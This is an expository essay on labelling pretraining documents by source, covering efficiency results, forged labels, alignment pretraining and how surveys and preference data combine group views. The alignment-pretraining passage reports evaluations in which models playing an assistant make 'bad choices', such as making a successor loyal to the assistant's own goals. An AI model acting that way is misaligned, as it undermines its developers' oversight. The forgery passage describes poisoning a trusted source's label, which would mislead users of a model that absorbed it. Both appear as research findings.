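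Labelled opinions could also be easier to contain in pretraining than in these experiments. Slocum's team usually implanted one claim at a time in a finished model, and every synthetic document took the same side, so the label in the cake experiment didn't help the model predict which side a document would take. In pretraining it would help, because the Gazette and the dog club would disagree from the start. On the other hand, a new model has no existing opinions that could keep it from adopting a labelled one. Slocum and colleagues also note that they studied isolated facts, not beliefs about what is right.

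A direct test would need four models trained from scratch, one for each combination of with or without publisher B's articles and with or without labels. Researchers would ask each model about the policy without giving a label. In the two-publisher example, B's articles should move the answer by 14 points in the models trained without labels. If they moved it by only 3 points in the models trained with labels, the labels would be keeping most of B's influence out of unlabelled answers, whereas a 14-point shift would mean they kept none of it out. Testing before and after the cooldown would show how much of this effect the cooldown undoes.

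### Choosing the default instead

A developer can also choose the unlabelled answer and add training text that leads the model to give it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for the behaviour of AI systems, pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. The team then had the models play an AI assistant and choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant had to decide whether to make a successor system loyal to the assistant's own goals.

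| Pretraining text | Bad choices, topics covered by the synthetic documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the advantage remained after later training as a chat assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples reduced average scores on general ability by two to four points.

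In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments expressing chosen values into other people's documents. The values were set out in a written constitution. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging what each document had said so far by the constitution. A special token before each comment marked the change of speaker. After pretraining, the team trained the models on conversations in which the assistant speaks in the same voice as the comments.

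The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. A model trained on the same comments only in the last stage of pretraining showed no such improvement, but it resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers at least as well as the model trained with them throughout.

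Tice's team found that timing mattered much less. After chat training, their model trained on good examples throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one trained on them only in the final 1% of training. The two projects used different texts and tests, so the disagreement is hard to interpret. Tice's documents describe an AI system making choices much like those in the test, and a model may learn that pattern quickly even late in training. Learning to apply general values to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer. Large training runs were too expensive for either team to repeat many times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

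The persona experiment also provides some evidence on containment, because the model learned the opinions in the comments after a label. The comments affected responses to the moral dilemmas only when the later conversations matched them in style and content. Using the same special token in those conversations made little difference. After chat training, the team replaced the token with the ordinary word "assistant" in the prompts, and the models' values hardly changed. Whether the models expressed these values therefore depended much more on the kind of conversation than on the label before it. This suggests that a token alone may not keep a view out of unlabelled answers, although Minder and colleagues wanted the values to spread and trained the model accordingly.

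Setting the default this way doesn't depend on labels keeping views out of unlabelled answers, but it covers only the subjects the developer thought to write about. A constitution may tell a model to value truthfulness and justice without mentioning dogs. If asked about dog leads in the park, the model would probably still mix the views of the Gazette, the dog club and everyone else who had written on the subject.

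## Effects on training efficiency and on general ability

Few developers would label a whole corpus just to keep viewpoints attributable. They are more likely to do it if labels also make training cheaper or improve the model, without making it worse at ordinary questions. Researchers have found modest gains on benchmarks, and some drawbacks when the label is missing.

### The same score with a third less data

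Gao and colleagues compared standard pretraining with their MeCo recipe, which trains on labelled text and ends with a cooldown on unlabelled text. They tested models with 1.6 billion parameters on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Each prompt gave five worked examples before the question and included no labels.

| Training | Tokens | Perplexity | Ten-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 13.2 | 55.7 |
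| Standard, with more text | 240 billion | 12.9 | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 13.3 | 56.7 |

MeCo reached the same average score as a standard model trained on 50% more text. However, it was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, than a standard model trained on the same amount.

Most of the gain came from two tests. OpenBookQA rose from 46.0 to 51.2 and TruthfulQA from 35.2 to 38.5, while the other eight tests improved by an average of only 0.2 points. Neither test tracks progress very well in these experiments. As the standard model trained, its OpenBookQA score fluctuated between 43.8 and 50.2, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2. The extra 80 billion tokens also helped mainly on these two tests, but they raised the other eight by about 0.5 points. The claim that labels save a third of the data therefore depends a good deal on which tests are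 averaged.

Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once because pretraining is expensive. To estimate the noise, they took a standard model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different text. The average scores differed by at most 0.2 points. However, the three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so this check probably underestimates how much two separate runs would differ. MeCo's gains of 0.2 to 1.1 points at three other model sizes and on two other corpora are better evidence. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters. StepFun used labels in a model with 196 billion, but the appendix describing them in *Step 3.5 Flash* doesn't compare it with a model trained without labels.

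### Labels that only group documents

An address such as en.wikipedia.org might help because its words suggest an encyclopedia. Gao and colleagues tested this with the random strings described earlier, which gave all pages from a site the same meaningless label. They also tried labels with more or less detail.

| Label | Ten-task average |
|---|---|
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
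| Full address | 56.8 |
| Short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Domain name for the most common 2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.3 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| No label | 55.7 |

The random strings worked as well as the real names, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model might learn which groups are worth more attention, or might use the groups to organise what it learns without judging their quality. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

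Topic labels worked about as well as source labels, which makes this result less encouraging for attribution, since a topic label would group the Gazette's editorial with the dog club's reply. For a developer who cares only about benchmarks, the only reason to prefer source labels is that the addresses already exist, while writing the topic labels took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training the model.

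Labelling small sites seems worthwhile. When the team kept only the names of sites with more than about 100 documents, the average fell by 0.4 points. That is a small difference for single runs, but it gives developers some reason to keep the labels of local newspapers.

### From web addresses to finer labels

In May 2025, Fan and colleagues reported that, of the labels they tested, only web addresses sped up pretraining. Quality scores and broad topic labels did not help. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and tested it on nine benchmarks. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with full addresses averaged 47.8, compared with 46.7 for a standard model, and it reached the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens.

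The experiments also tested whether addresses worked only because they were longer than the other labels. Adding a quality score or topic to the address made the label longer but removed the gain. An empty pair of label markers had no effect.

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's advantage. The model they trained with that recipe averaged 46.7, the same as with standard training. They suggest that differences in the data, models and testing software may explain this. The original MeCo experiments also used a peak learning rate ten times higher, which could matter for a method that depends on a short final stage. Both teams found that addresses can help, but the best way to prepare the model for unlabelled text remains unsettled.

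In November 2025, *Beyond URLs* revised the conclusion that only addresses help. It found that other labels can help too, but they have to be fine-grained. It replaced the whole-number quality score with a two-digit one, and the 576 topic labels with open-ended descriptions from a language model. The model with fine quality scores matched 100 billion tokens of standard training after 60 billion, as did the model with addresses. The model with fine topics needed 80 billion. Both finished with an average of 47.3, compared with 47.7 for addresses and 46.7 for standard training.

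Labelling documents with both an address and a fine-grained quality score sped up early training, but the advantage shrank as training continued, and the final model was about as good as one trained without labels. Labels that help separately may not help together, so anyone who wants to add the author, date and publisher to every document should test the combination.

The team also trained a model with the same five new tokens before almost every document, so that the tokens carried no information about its source. This model averaged 47.1, 0.4 points above standard training. Its attention to the tokens differed between good and poor text, and the team concludes that it had learned to use them to represent quality. The result may also mean that some of the gain from real labels has little to do with their content. However, a difference of 0.4 points is hard to interpret, because the averages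 for successful methods come from three runs each, while the standard model's appears to come from one.

Using only the domain gave an average of 47.2, and using only the part of the address after it gave 46.9, so neither matched the full address. The second part often summarises the page, as in "dogs-on-leads", and it reduced the training loss almost as fast as the full address did. The team attributes this to the model copying words from the address when it predicts the article. A fall in training loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about a publisher.

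Putting the label after the text, as a developer would to teach tracing, had smaller effects. The average was 46.8 with addresses in that position, almost the same as with standard training, and 47.3 with fine topics. Training a model to name its sources this way probably won't make it much more capable, but it didn't lower the average.

### Useful facts among junk

Labels might also help a model memorize selectively. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of invented people, which gave details such as birth date, university and employer. The facts were random, so the researchers could calculate how much information a model had stored. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities, for example, takes about 16 bits.

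Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could store about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared about 100 times in training, in varied wording. They then added junk until it made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk was also biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for useful facts fell to about a twentieth of what it had been.

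They then put one special token before every useful biography. Capacity recovered to half its original level, and fully recovered when the model saw each useful fact 300 times. Without the token, 300 exposures brought capacity back to only a third of its original level. The training data did not explain that the token marked useful text. The model presumably learned that facts after the token appeared again, so remembering them improved later predictions.

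Junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no harm. Storing those facts takes little capacity, whereas junk that keeps introducing new people gives the model far more to store.

Allen-Zhu and Li infer that putting a domain name before every web page would greatly increase how much knowledge a model can store. Real websites are much less sharply divided than the two groups of biographies, and the MeCo gains are far smaller. Labels could also improve a model's general knowledge while weakening its memory of local sources, though neither study tested this. If a model learns to remember text from sources whose facts recur elsewhere, it may process the Gazette's report on a council vote, which no other site mentions, more like junk than like an encyclopedia article.

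Larger models may need less help with low-quality text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models without labels on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, one of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the whole sample than on any filtered version, but a model with 15 million parameters did not. Documents of random letters also did little harm to the larger models, and some of these models benefited from extra web pages with their words shuffled.

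The two studies conflict less than their conclusions seem to. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well models predicted clean text, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many specific facts they stored. The junk data also differed, since random letters are easy to distinguish from English, but the junk biographies had the same form as the useful ones. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text that resembles good text could still do harm. A label would be most useful for that kind of text, because the wording does little to distinguish it from good text.

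This tolerance also requires an enormous amount of computing. They estimate that training on the full Common Crawl collection they sampled from might beat training on a filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. Training Step 3.5 Flash took about 10²⁴, by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter for each training token. Labels could therefore remain useful for a long time, even if they eventually stop helping the largest models.

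### When the label is missing

The clearest drawback is a loss of performance on unlabelled questions, which MeCo's cooldown is meant to prevent. Without a cooldown, the model averaged 50.3 on these questions across ten tasks, compared with 55.7 for standard training. Scores fell from 42.7 to 28.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 64.8 to 37.2 on CommonsenseQA. A standard model does better on both tests after only a tenth of the training.

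The knowledge was probably still in the model. The MeCo model was trained on unlabelled text for its last 16 billion tokens and scored 44.1 on ARC-Challenge, whereas a new model trained on 16 billion tokens scored 34.2. This cooldown was too short to have taught everything the model seemed to lack, so it must mostly have made existing knowledge available without a label.

A cooldown repairs the benchmark scores but may not repair everything, because a model that usually received the source as a label had less reason to learn to infer it from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using an artificial language in which they knew the exact source of every sentence.

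### Hidden sources in an artificial language

The language uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace each symbol with a short string of other symbols. Each sentence starts as one symbol and goes through five levels of replacement. Each level uses one of two sets of rules, chosen at random. The five choices together act as the sentence's source, so there are 32 possible sources.

A toy version with two levels shows how a source shapes a sentence:

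| Level | Rule set 0 | Rule set 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | S → A B | S → B B A |
| Second | A → 01, B → 110 | A → 00, B → 101 |

If the source is (0, 1), the first level turns S into A B and the second turns A B into 00101. If the source is (0, 0), the sentence is 01110. Someone who sees only the opening 0 can't tell which of the two sources produced it, but someone who also sees the next symbol can. In the real experiment, each symbol could also have several replacements within a rule set, so one source produced many sentences.

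The experiment had three steps:

1. Train small models on these sentences. Half of the sentences have a label that reveals the choices at the first one, three or five levels, and the other half have blank tokens in its place. A control model sees only blanks.
2. Give the finished models the openings of new sentences, without labels, and check whether simple classifiers can identify the source from the models' internal states.
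3. Let the models complete the sentences and check whether the results follow the grammar.

After an opening of five symbols, the classifiers did little better than chance on models trained with three or five levels of labels, but much better on the control model. The gap had mostly disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols. The percentage of completed sentences that were grammatically correct followed a similar pattern, as the table shows.

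| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One level | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three levels | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Five levels | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture formula from the two-publisher example, with labels in place of publishers. Labelled sentences make it easier to learn how each source continues a sentence, because the label identifies which rules apply. But they give the model no practice at inferring the label from the opening. Poor inference hurts predictions most after a short opening, which contains few clues. A long opening makes the source fairly obvious, so the model can benefit from having learned each source's rules well. The benefit appeared with partial labels, while the model with all five levels only roughly matched the control.

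One result doesn't fit this explanation well. When given no labels, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well at every position the team measured. After five symbols, for instance, the loss was 0.8867 for the control and 0.8866 for the model with five levels of labels. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of the rules offsets worse inference of the source, but the two effects seem unlikely to balance so exactly at every position.

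The way the models completed sentences may have exaggerated the failures. When the opening was a single symbol, the model with one level of labels averaged 20% correct with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what one perfect run and four complete failures would give. If each model always chose the most probable next symbol, identical openings would lead to the same sentence, and one mistake could count hundreds of times. The classifiers avoid this problem, so they are better evidence, but they show only that the source was harder to read from the model's internal state. The equal losses suggest that the model could still use some of that information.

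### What this could mean for viewpoints

People often ask language models short questions with few clues about the source. In the earlier two-publisher example, an opening in publisher B's style should lower the probability of a favourable verdict on the policy from 0.76 to 0.48. A model that had become poor at recognising B from a short opening would stay nearer to 0.76, so it would continue B's article with a favourable verdict too often unless the user named the publisher.

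This weakness could sometimes be useful, because a user who asks for the model's own answer may not want it to change when the question happens to sound like B. But a model that responds less to style may still include B's opinions in its default answers, by mixing the opinions of all its sources in the same way however the question is written.

Evidence from real text is more reassuring. Fan and colleagues found that training with addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt contained five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it contained none. They take this as support for the finding about long prompts. Even with the short prompts, the labelled model did no worse than the standard one.

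*Beyond URLs* tested authorship more directly, with 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 writers. It used small classifiers to identify the writer from a model's internal state after at most 100 tokens, with no address in the prompt. The classifiers did best on models trained with addresses or fine topics and worst on the standard model. If labels made models ignore clues to the source, the standard model should have done best. The two experiments are compatible if 100 tokens contain enough clues, since the gap in the artificial language had also mostly closed by then. Repeating the Guardian test with five or ten tokens would show whether real labels cause the same problem with short openings.

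### The cost of adding labels

Labels take up space that could hold text. If an address takes 20 tokens, repeating it for each piece of 4,096 tokens takes up about 0.5% of the space. For a short news item of 400 tokens, it takes up 5%, which is still far less than the identifiers after every sentence took up in Khalifa's tracing experiment.

Labels can also make it easier to train on several documents in one sequence. Gao and colleagues normally prevent the model from attending to unrelated documents in the same sequence. When they allowed it, the standard model's average score fell from 55.7 to 55.0, while MeCo's barely changed. They suggest that the addresses helped the model handle the unrelated text.

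The main practical burden is keeping each label attached to the right text through the filtering, deduplication and rewriting that happen between the crawl and the training run. If forty newspapers carry the same agency story and deduplication keeps one copy, its label names the newspaper that copy came from. The label correctly records where the text appeared, but it credits the article solely to a newspaper that may not have written it.

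### Wrong and forged labels

The MeCo and Fan experiments used addresses from existing corpora and did not deliberately mislabel documents, so they don't show how many labeling errors a model can tolerate. The random strings aren't evidence of tolerance either, because they replaced only the names of the groups, and each document stayed in the correct group.

Some arithmetic suggests that errors would hurt small sources most. Take 100 articles about the policy, 80 from publisher A and 20 from publisher B, and suppose that 5% from each carry the other publisher's label. B's label then covers 19 of its own articles and four of A's. A model that learned these articles perfectly would give B's probability of calling the policy good as

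(19 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.9) / 23 = 0.32,

instead of the correct 0.20. The answer under A's label would hardly change, from 0.90 to 0.89. An error rate that looks harmless across the whole corpus can therefore badly distort the views of a small publisher.

Some labels are easier to forge than others. A crawler records the address it visited, so the dog club can't get its pages labeled with the Gazette's address just by claiming it. But it could buy an old newspaper's expired domain and get that newspaper's label. Author names and publication dates are easier to fake, because they usually come from the page itself. A publisher could also write in whatever style gets a high score for quality.

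The label's format also affects how easily it can be faked. MeCo's label is ordinary text, which any page can imitate. Special tokens around the label, as in Fan's method, make this harder if the developer ensures that text from a web page can never produce those tokens. A publisher could also register a name that resembles a trusted one. Invented addresses change a MeCo model's answers, so the model could associate a lookalike address with some of the same things as the real site. Using random strings as labels would prevent this, since similar names would get unrelated labels.

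Labels could make a successful forgery more damaging than the same text without a label. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a tag with a good record increased the influence of new claims on answers given without the tag. If web addresses work the same way, a forger who got false articles under a reliable newspaper's address would benefit from the newspaper's record. Ten forged articles would make little difference to a site with a million pages, but added to a local paper's 100 articles, they would make up one in eleven of the documents under its label.

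## From the views of sources to the values of a population

A city council could ask a model trained with source labels for the Gazette's and the dog club's views on dog leads, but it still wouldn't know what the city's residents want. Labels help with estimating each source's view, but getting from those views to the values of a population also requires deciding how much weight each source gets and choosing a rule for combining them, and labels don't help with either.

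### Documents, readers and residents

The simplest rule is a weighted average,

population estimate = Σₛ wₛ × vₛ,

where vₛ is the view of source *s* and the weights wₛ add up to one. In the two-publisher example, weighting A's view of the policy (0.9) and B's (0.2) by their shares of the documents gives the familiar unlabelled answer of 0.76. If the two publishers have equally many readers, weighting by readership gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

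Both figures describe articles, not what readers think. A poll might find that 50% of A's readers and 40% of B's approve of the policy. The average would then be 45%, so most readers would not approve. The poll would still leave out people who read neither publisher. The result also depends on how the publishers' figures are combined. If each publisher counted as one vote for the verdict more common in its articles, the result would be a tie.

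Surveys can test how well a group's text can stand in for its members' opinions. Two studies did this with models that are old and small by current standards.

### What partisan tweets predict

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *COMMUNITYLM*, trained one model on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. To count as a Democrat, a user had to follow at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones. To count as a Republican, a user had to follow at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. For each party, the team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on about 4.76 million tweets.

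The team tested the models against the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, which in April 2020 had asked people to rate 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100. For each figure or group, the team had both models write 1,000 tweets beginning with words such as "Joe Biden is the". A classifier scored each tweet as negative, neutral or positive, and the team predicted that the party whose model had the higher average score had also given the higher ratings in the survey.

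With the best prompt, the specially trained models were right 97.33% of the time over five repeats, or on about 29 of the 30 items. Always answering "Democrats" would get 21 right. Searching the same tweets for a person's surname and averaging the sentiment of the matches got 28, as did a version of GPT-3 with no partisan training when its prompt began "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The specially trained models therefore gained about one item over the best alternatives, and the team identified the best prompt using the same 30 items. The worst of their four prompts scored 84.67%.

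About two thirds of the tweets the models wrote with the best prompt already appeared in their training data, which may be why a plain search did almost as well. The one item they consistently got wrong was "White people", whom the two parties rated only 5.9 points apart. Both models also ranked the politician Andrew Yang very highly, which the team attributes to who uses Twitter.

The test was lenient because it checked only which party was more favourable. A pair of models that exaggerated every disagreement could get a perfect score. The Republican model's most likely next word after "Dr. Fauci is a" was "liar" and the Democratic model's was "hero", but in the survey, the parties' average ratings of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, differed by only 8.4 points.

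### What the news predicts about its readers

Most people don't write about politics, but many read or watch the news. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, tested whether the news a group receives predicts its survey answers. They adapted a separate copy of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to a week of coronavirus news from each of CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and National Public Radio. They then compared the models' answers with those from surveys that had asked people for their main news source.

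To score an answer, the team turned the survey question into a sentence with a gap, such as "Requiring most businesses ... to close is ___". They then divided the probability of "necessary" and its synonyms in the adapted model by their probability in ordinary BERT. The scores correlated at 0.458 with the shares of people who chose each answer, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those shares. The correlation for BERT without any news training was 0.274. Predictions were better for groups in which more people followed the news closely.

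On consumer confidence, the average correlation was only 0.104. It was 0.376 for questions about how the country's economy had changed, but slightly negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. This difference makes sense because economics reporters don't know whether a particular reader's retirement looks more comfortable than it did five years ago. The measurement was also weaker here because the survey didn't record people's news sources, so the team had to infer them from age and other traits.

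None of this shows that the news changed anyone's mind. People tend to choose outlets they already agree with, and Chu and colleagues say they did not measure causes.

### What one labelled model would have to match

Both teams trained a separate model for each group, so Republican tweets can't affect the Democratic model. But this becomes expensive with hundreds of groups, and each model learns only from its own group's text. A single model with party or outlet labels could learn about Anthony Fauci or the economy from every group's text, but it would have to keep the groups' opinions separate in one set of weights.

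A model trained with labels is worth using only if it does at least as well as the separate models on the same surveys. It should also predict how far apart the groups are, since a search predicted the direction of the difference almost as well. And it should beat a model trained without labels that is given the group's name in its prompt. GPT-3 scored 28 of 30 when prompted this way. A labelled model may not meet these standards. In the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, labels brought the larger model no closer to the real distribution of answers on the World Values Survey.

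The survey results would have to be absent from the model's training data. Jiang's tweets stop on the day the survey began, so the models couldn't have been trained on the results. This is harder to ensure with large models. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on a 2022 survey whose results came out seven months before the model's training data ends, and acknowledges that the data may include summaries of them.

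### Training on survey answers directly

A developer who wants to predict survey answers can train on surveys instead of tweets. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built from 3,362 questions in American opinion polls. Each training example names a group, such as people who live in the South, and gives a question and the share of that group that chose each answer. A single model learns to reproduce those shares for all 22 groups in the training data. The group's description works much like a source label, although it identifies a population rather than a document.

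The table shows how far various predictions were from the real answers to a separate set of about 500 questions. The measure is earth mover's distance, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 |
| Separate models for different communities, combined by another model | 0.285 |
| Llama 3 70B with the group named in the prompt | 0.138 |
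| Llama 3 70B after training on SubPOP | 0.094 |
| A random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 |

Training removed about a third of the prompted model's error, but the remaining error was three times what random sampling would produce. The separate community models did worse than giving every answer the same probability. They were better than prompting at naming the most popular answer, but they put too much probability on it. We can't tell from this comparison whether labels work better than separate models, because only the SubPOP model was trained on survey answers.

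The most interesting result for labels is that the model learned something general about how to use a description of a group, which carried over to groups it had never trained on. SubPOP's training data did not divide people by age, yet training closed 44% of the gap between the prompted 7-billion-parameter model and the resampled respondents when the prompt described people aged 65 or over. After training on only two of the six education levels, the model also reproduced the way opinions differ more between people whose levels of education are further apart.

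Suh and colleagues explain that surveys are good training data because they record who holds each opinion and pollsters design them to represent a population, whereas web text over-represents some groups and leaves others out. Source labels can identify who is speaking in web text, but they can't add the missing groups.

### How pooled ratings become a Borda count

Text is only one route by which people's values reach a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that explains their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for the reward model, known as Bradley-Terry, is

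p(raters prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))),

where u(a) is the score of answer *a*. Each answer has a single score, whoever is judging it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters disagree and the data doesn't identify them. The rater's identity is then an example of what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

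Suppose that raters compare three rules for the city park: dogs on leads, dogs free in the park, and dogs free even in the playground. Sixty percent rank the rules in that order, from best to worst. The other 40%, mostly from the dog club, want dogs free in the park, would also accept them free in the playground, and like leads least. The table shows how many raters prefer each rule to each alternative.

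| Rule | Over leads | Over free in the park | Over free, playground too | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Free in the park | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Free, playground too | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Letting dogs run free in the park ranks first, although 60% of the raters would choose leads over it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures gives "free in the park" a score 0.31 above "leads", so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer "free in the park", when the true figure is 40%. More data wouldn't correct this, because no single set of scores can fit both groups.

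The playground rule causes the reversal. Nobody ranks it first, but everybody prefers free dogs in the park to it, which raises the average for free dogs. If the raters had compared only leads and free dogs, leads would have won with 60%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of alternatives also affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes out ahead.

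Raters who understand this can exploit it. If the 60% claimed to prefer dogs in the playground to dogs free in the park, "free in the park" would drop to 40% and leads would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive whenever a developer pools their ratings.

In this example, a Borda count selects the only rule that no group ranks last, which some people would call a good compromise. But a developer who pools ratings ends up using a Borda count without choosing it. Pretraining on unlabelled text has a different default, which weights views by number of documents. A chatbot trained both ways inherits two methods of combining opinions, and its developers may not have examined either.

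### What knowing the rater changes

If each comparison comes with the rater's group, the developer can fit separate scores for the two groups and recover both rankings. The developer can then see that 60% of the raters put leads first and 40% put them last. A majority vote would choose leads, while a Borda count would still choose free dogs. Someone now has to choose the rule, because identifying the raters doesn't determine the answer. The same applies to the "good" and "bad" tokens of conditional training if their scores come from pooled ratings.

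A third possible rule is to choose whatever benefits people most on average, which requires knowing how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys each of the 80% who don't need it by one unit and benefits each of the other 20% by ten units. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grants. Pooled comparisons record only that 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves them out, not how strongly each group feels.

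Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them. Shirali's team extended this result to raters who sometimes choose inconsistently. With such raters, labels can make it possible to recover the ranking, because people choose less consistently between options that they rate nearly equal. A group that prefers one option 95% of the time presumably cares more than a group that prefers it 55% of the time. This assumes that inconsistency means the same thing in both groups, which would be hard for a developer to check.

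Even a little information about the rater helps. Shirali and colleagues designed a correction that needs only pairs of comparisons by the same person, who can remain anonymous. The pairs show how much raters differ from one another, and the correction uses this to adjust the predicted choices. When every group has judged every pair of responses, the team's method of training the language model directly will find the best policy with enough data, but it can learn only from comparisons on which all the groups agree. They proved that no method of that kind can use the rest. The alternative is to train a reward model for each group, which takes more computation and storage.

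Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that raters need to compare three answers at a time, because choices between two are not enough when differences between raters are unobserved.

### People who write and people who don't

Writers are not a random sample of a population, which is the most obvious objection to learning its values from text. In the poll that Jiang's team used, 69% of American Twitter users were Democrats and 26% were Republicans. The team corrected this imbalance by drawing equal numbers of tweets from the two parties, but that couldn't correct for the difference between Republicans who tweet and Republicans who don't. Author labels can't correct for that kind of difference either.

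Pollsters weight unbalanced samples, and a developer could do the same with labelled text. Suppose dog owners are 30% of the town but write 80% of the letters about dogs. Among the letter writers, 20% of owners and 80% of other people favour leads. Counting letters puts support for leads at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Weighting each group by its share of the town puts it at 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62, which is a majority.

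The weighting is valid only if the people who write resemble the other members of their group. Suppose the non-owners who write are the ones who were bitten or frightened, and only 50% of all non-owners favour leads. The correct figure is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41. Finding this error requires asking the people who didn't write, because no label on the letters can reveal it.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combine a model's predictions with a real survey in a way that tolerates errors of this kind. Their estimate is

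average prediction for the whole population + average of (answer − prediction) in the survey.

Suppose a model predicts from census records that 62% of the town favours leads. The council then surveys 200 residents. The model predicts that 60% of those residents favour leads, but only 45% do. The corrected estimate for the town is 62% + (45% − 60%) = 47%. This correction removes the model's bias, however large, as long as the survey and the census records represent the same population. The predictions make the estimate more precise if they explain some of the differences between people.

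Wei and Zhu tried this on 83 questions about health and opinions, and the gain from language models was small. On the opinion questions, the best language model made the survey as precise as one with 2.8% more respondents. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys gave a gain equivalent to as much as 7.5% more respondents. The language models were fairly small ones, such as GPT-5-mini, and were given only facts like age, income and occupation. A model with labelled text from people's local newspapers might do better, though Wei and Zhu didn't test this. Language models were more useful when little data existed. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as good as those of a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

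Surveys also miss the views of people who don't answer them. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, according to Chu and colleagues. Wei and Zhu say their method doesn't correct for people missing from the survey itself.

### What people say and what they think

People can also express views they don't hold, as when the Gazette's writer argues for leads because the owner asked. Chu and colleagues write that public opinion is "only a window into privately held beliefs". The survey answers used as the standard in all these studies are also expressed views, and people sometimes give the answer that makes them look good.

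A partial answer is to treat the setting as part of the source. If the same group supports mandatory dog leads in signed letters but opposes them in an anonymous survey, the difference suggests that some people feel pressure to conform. A label that recorded whether a text was signed, anonymous or written for an employer would help a model distinguish these cases. People's actions are also evidence, but they can be ambiguous. If residents vote for leads and then let their own dogs loose, their behaviour could reflect weakness of will as easily as their real opinion.

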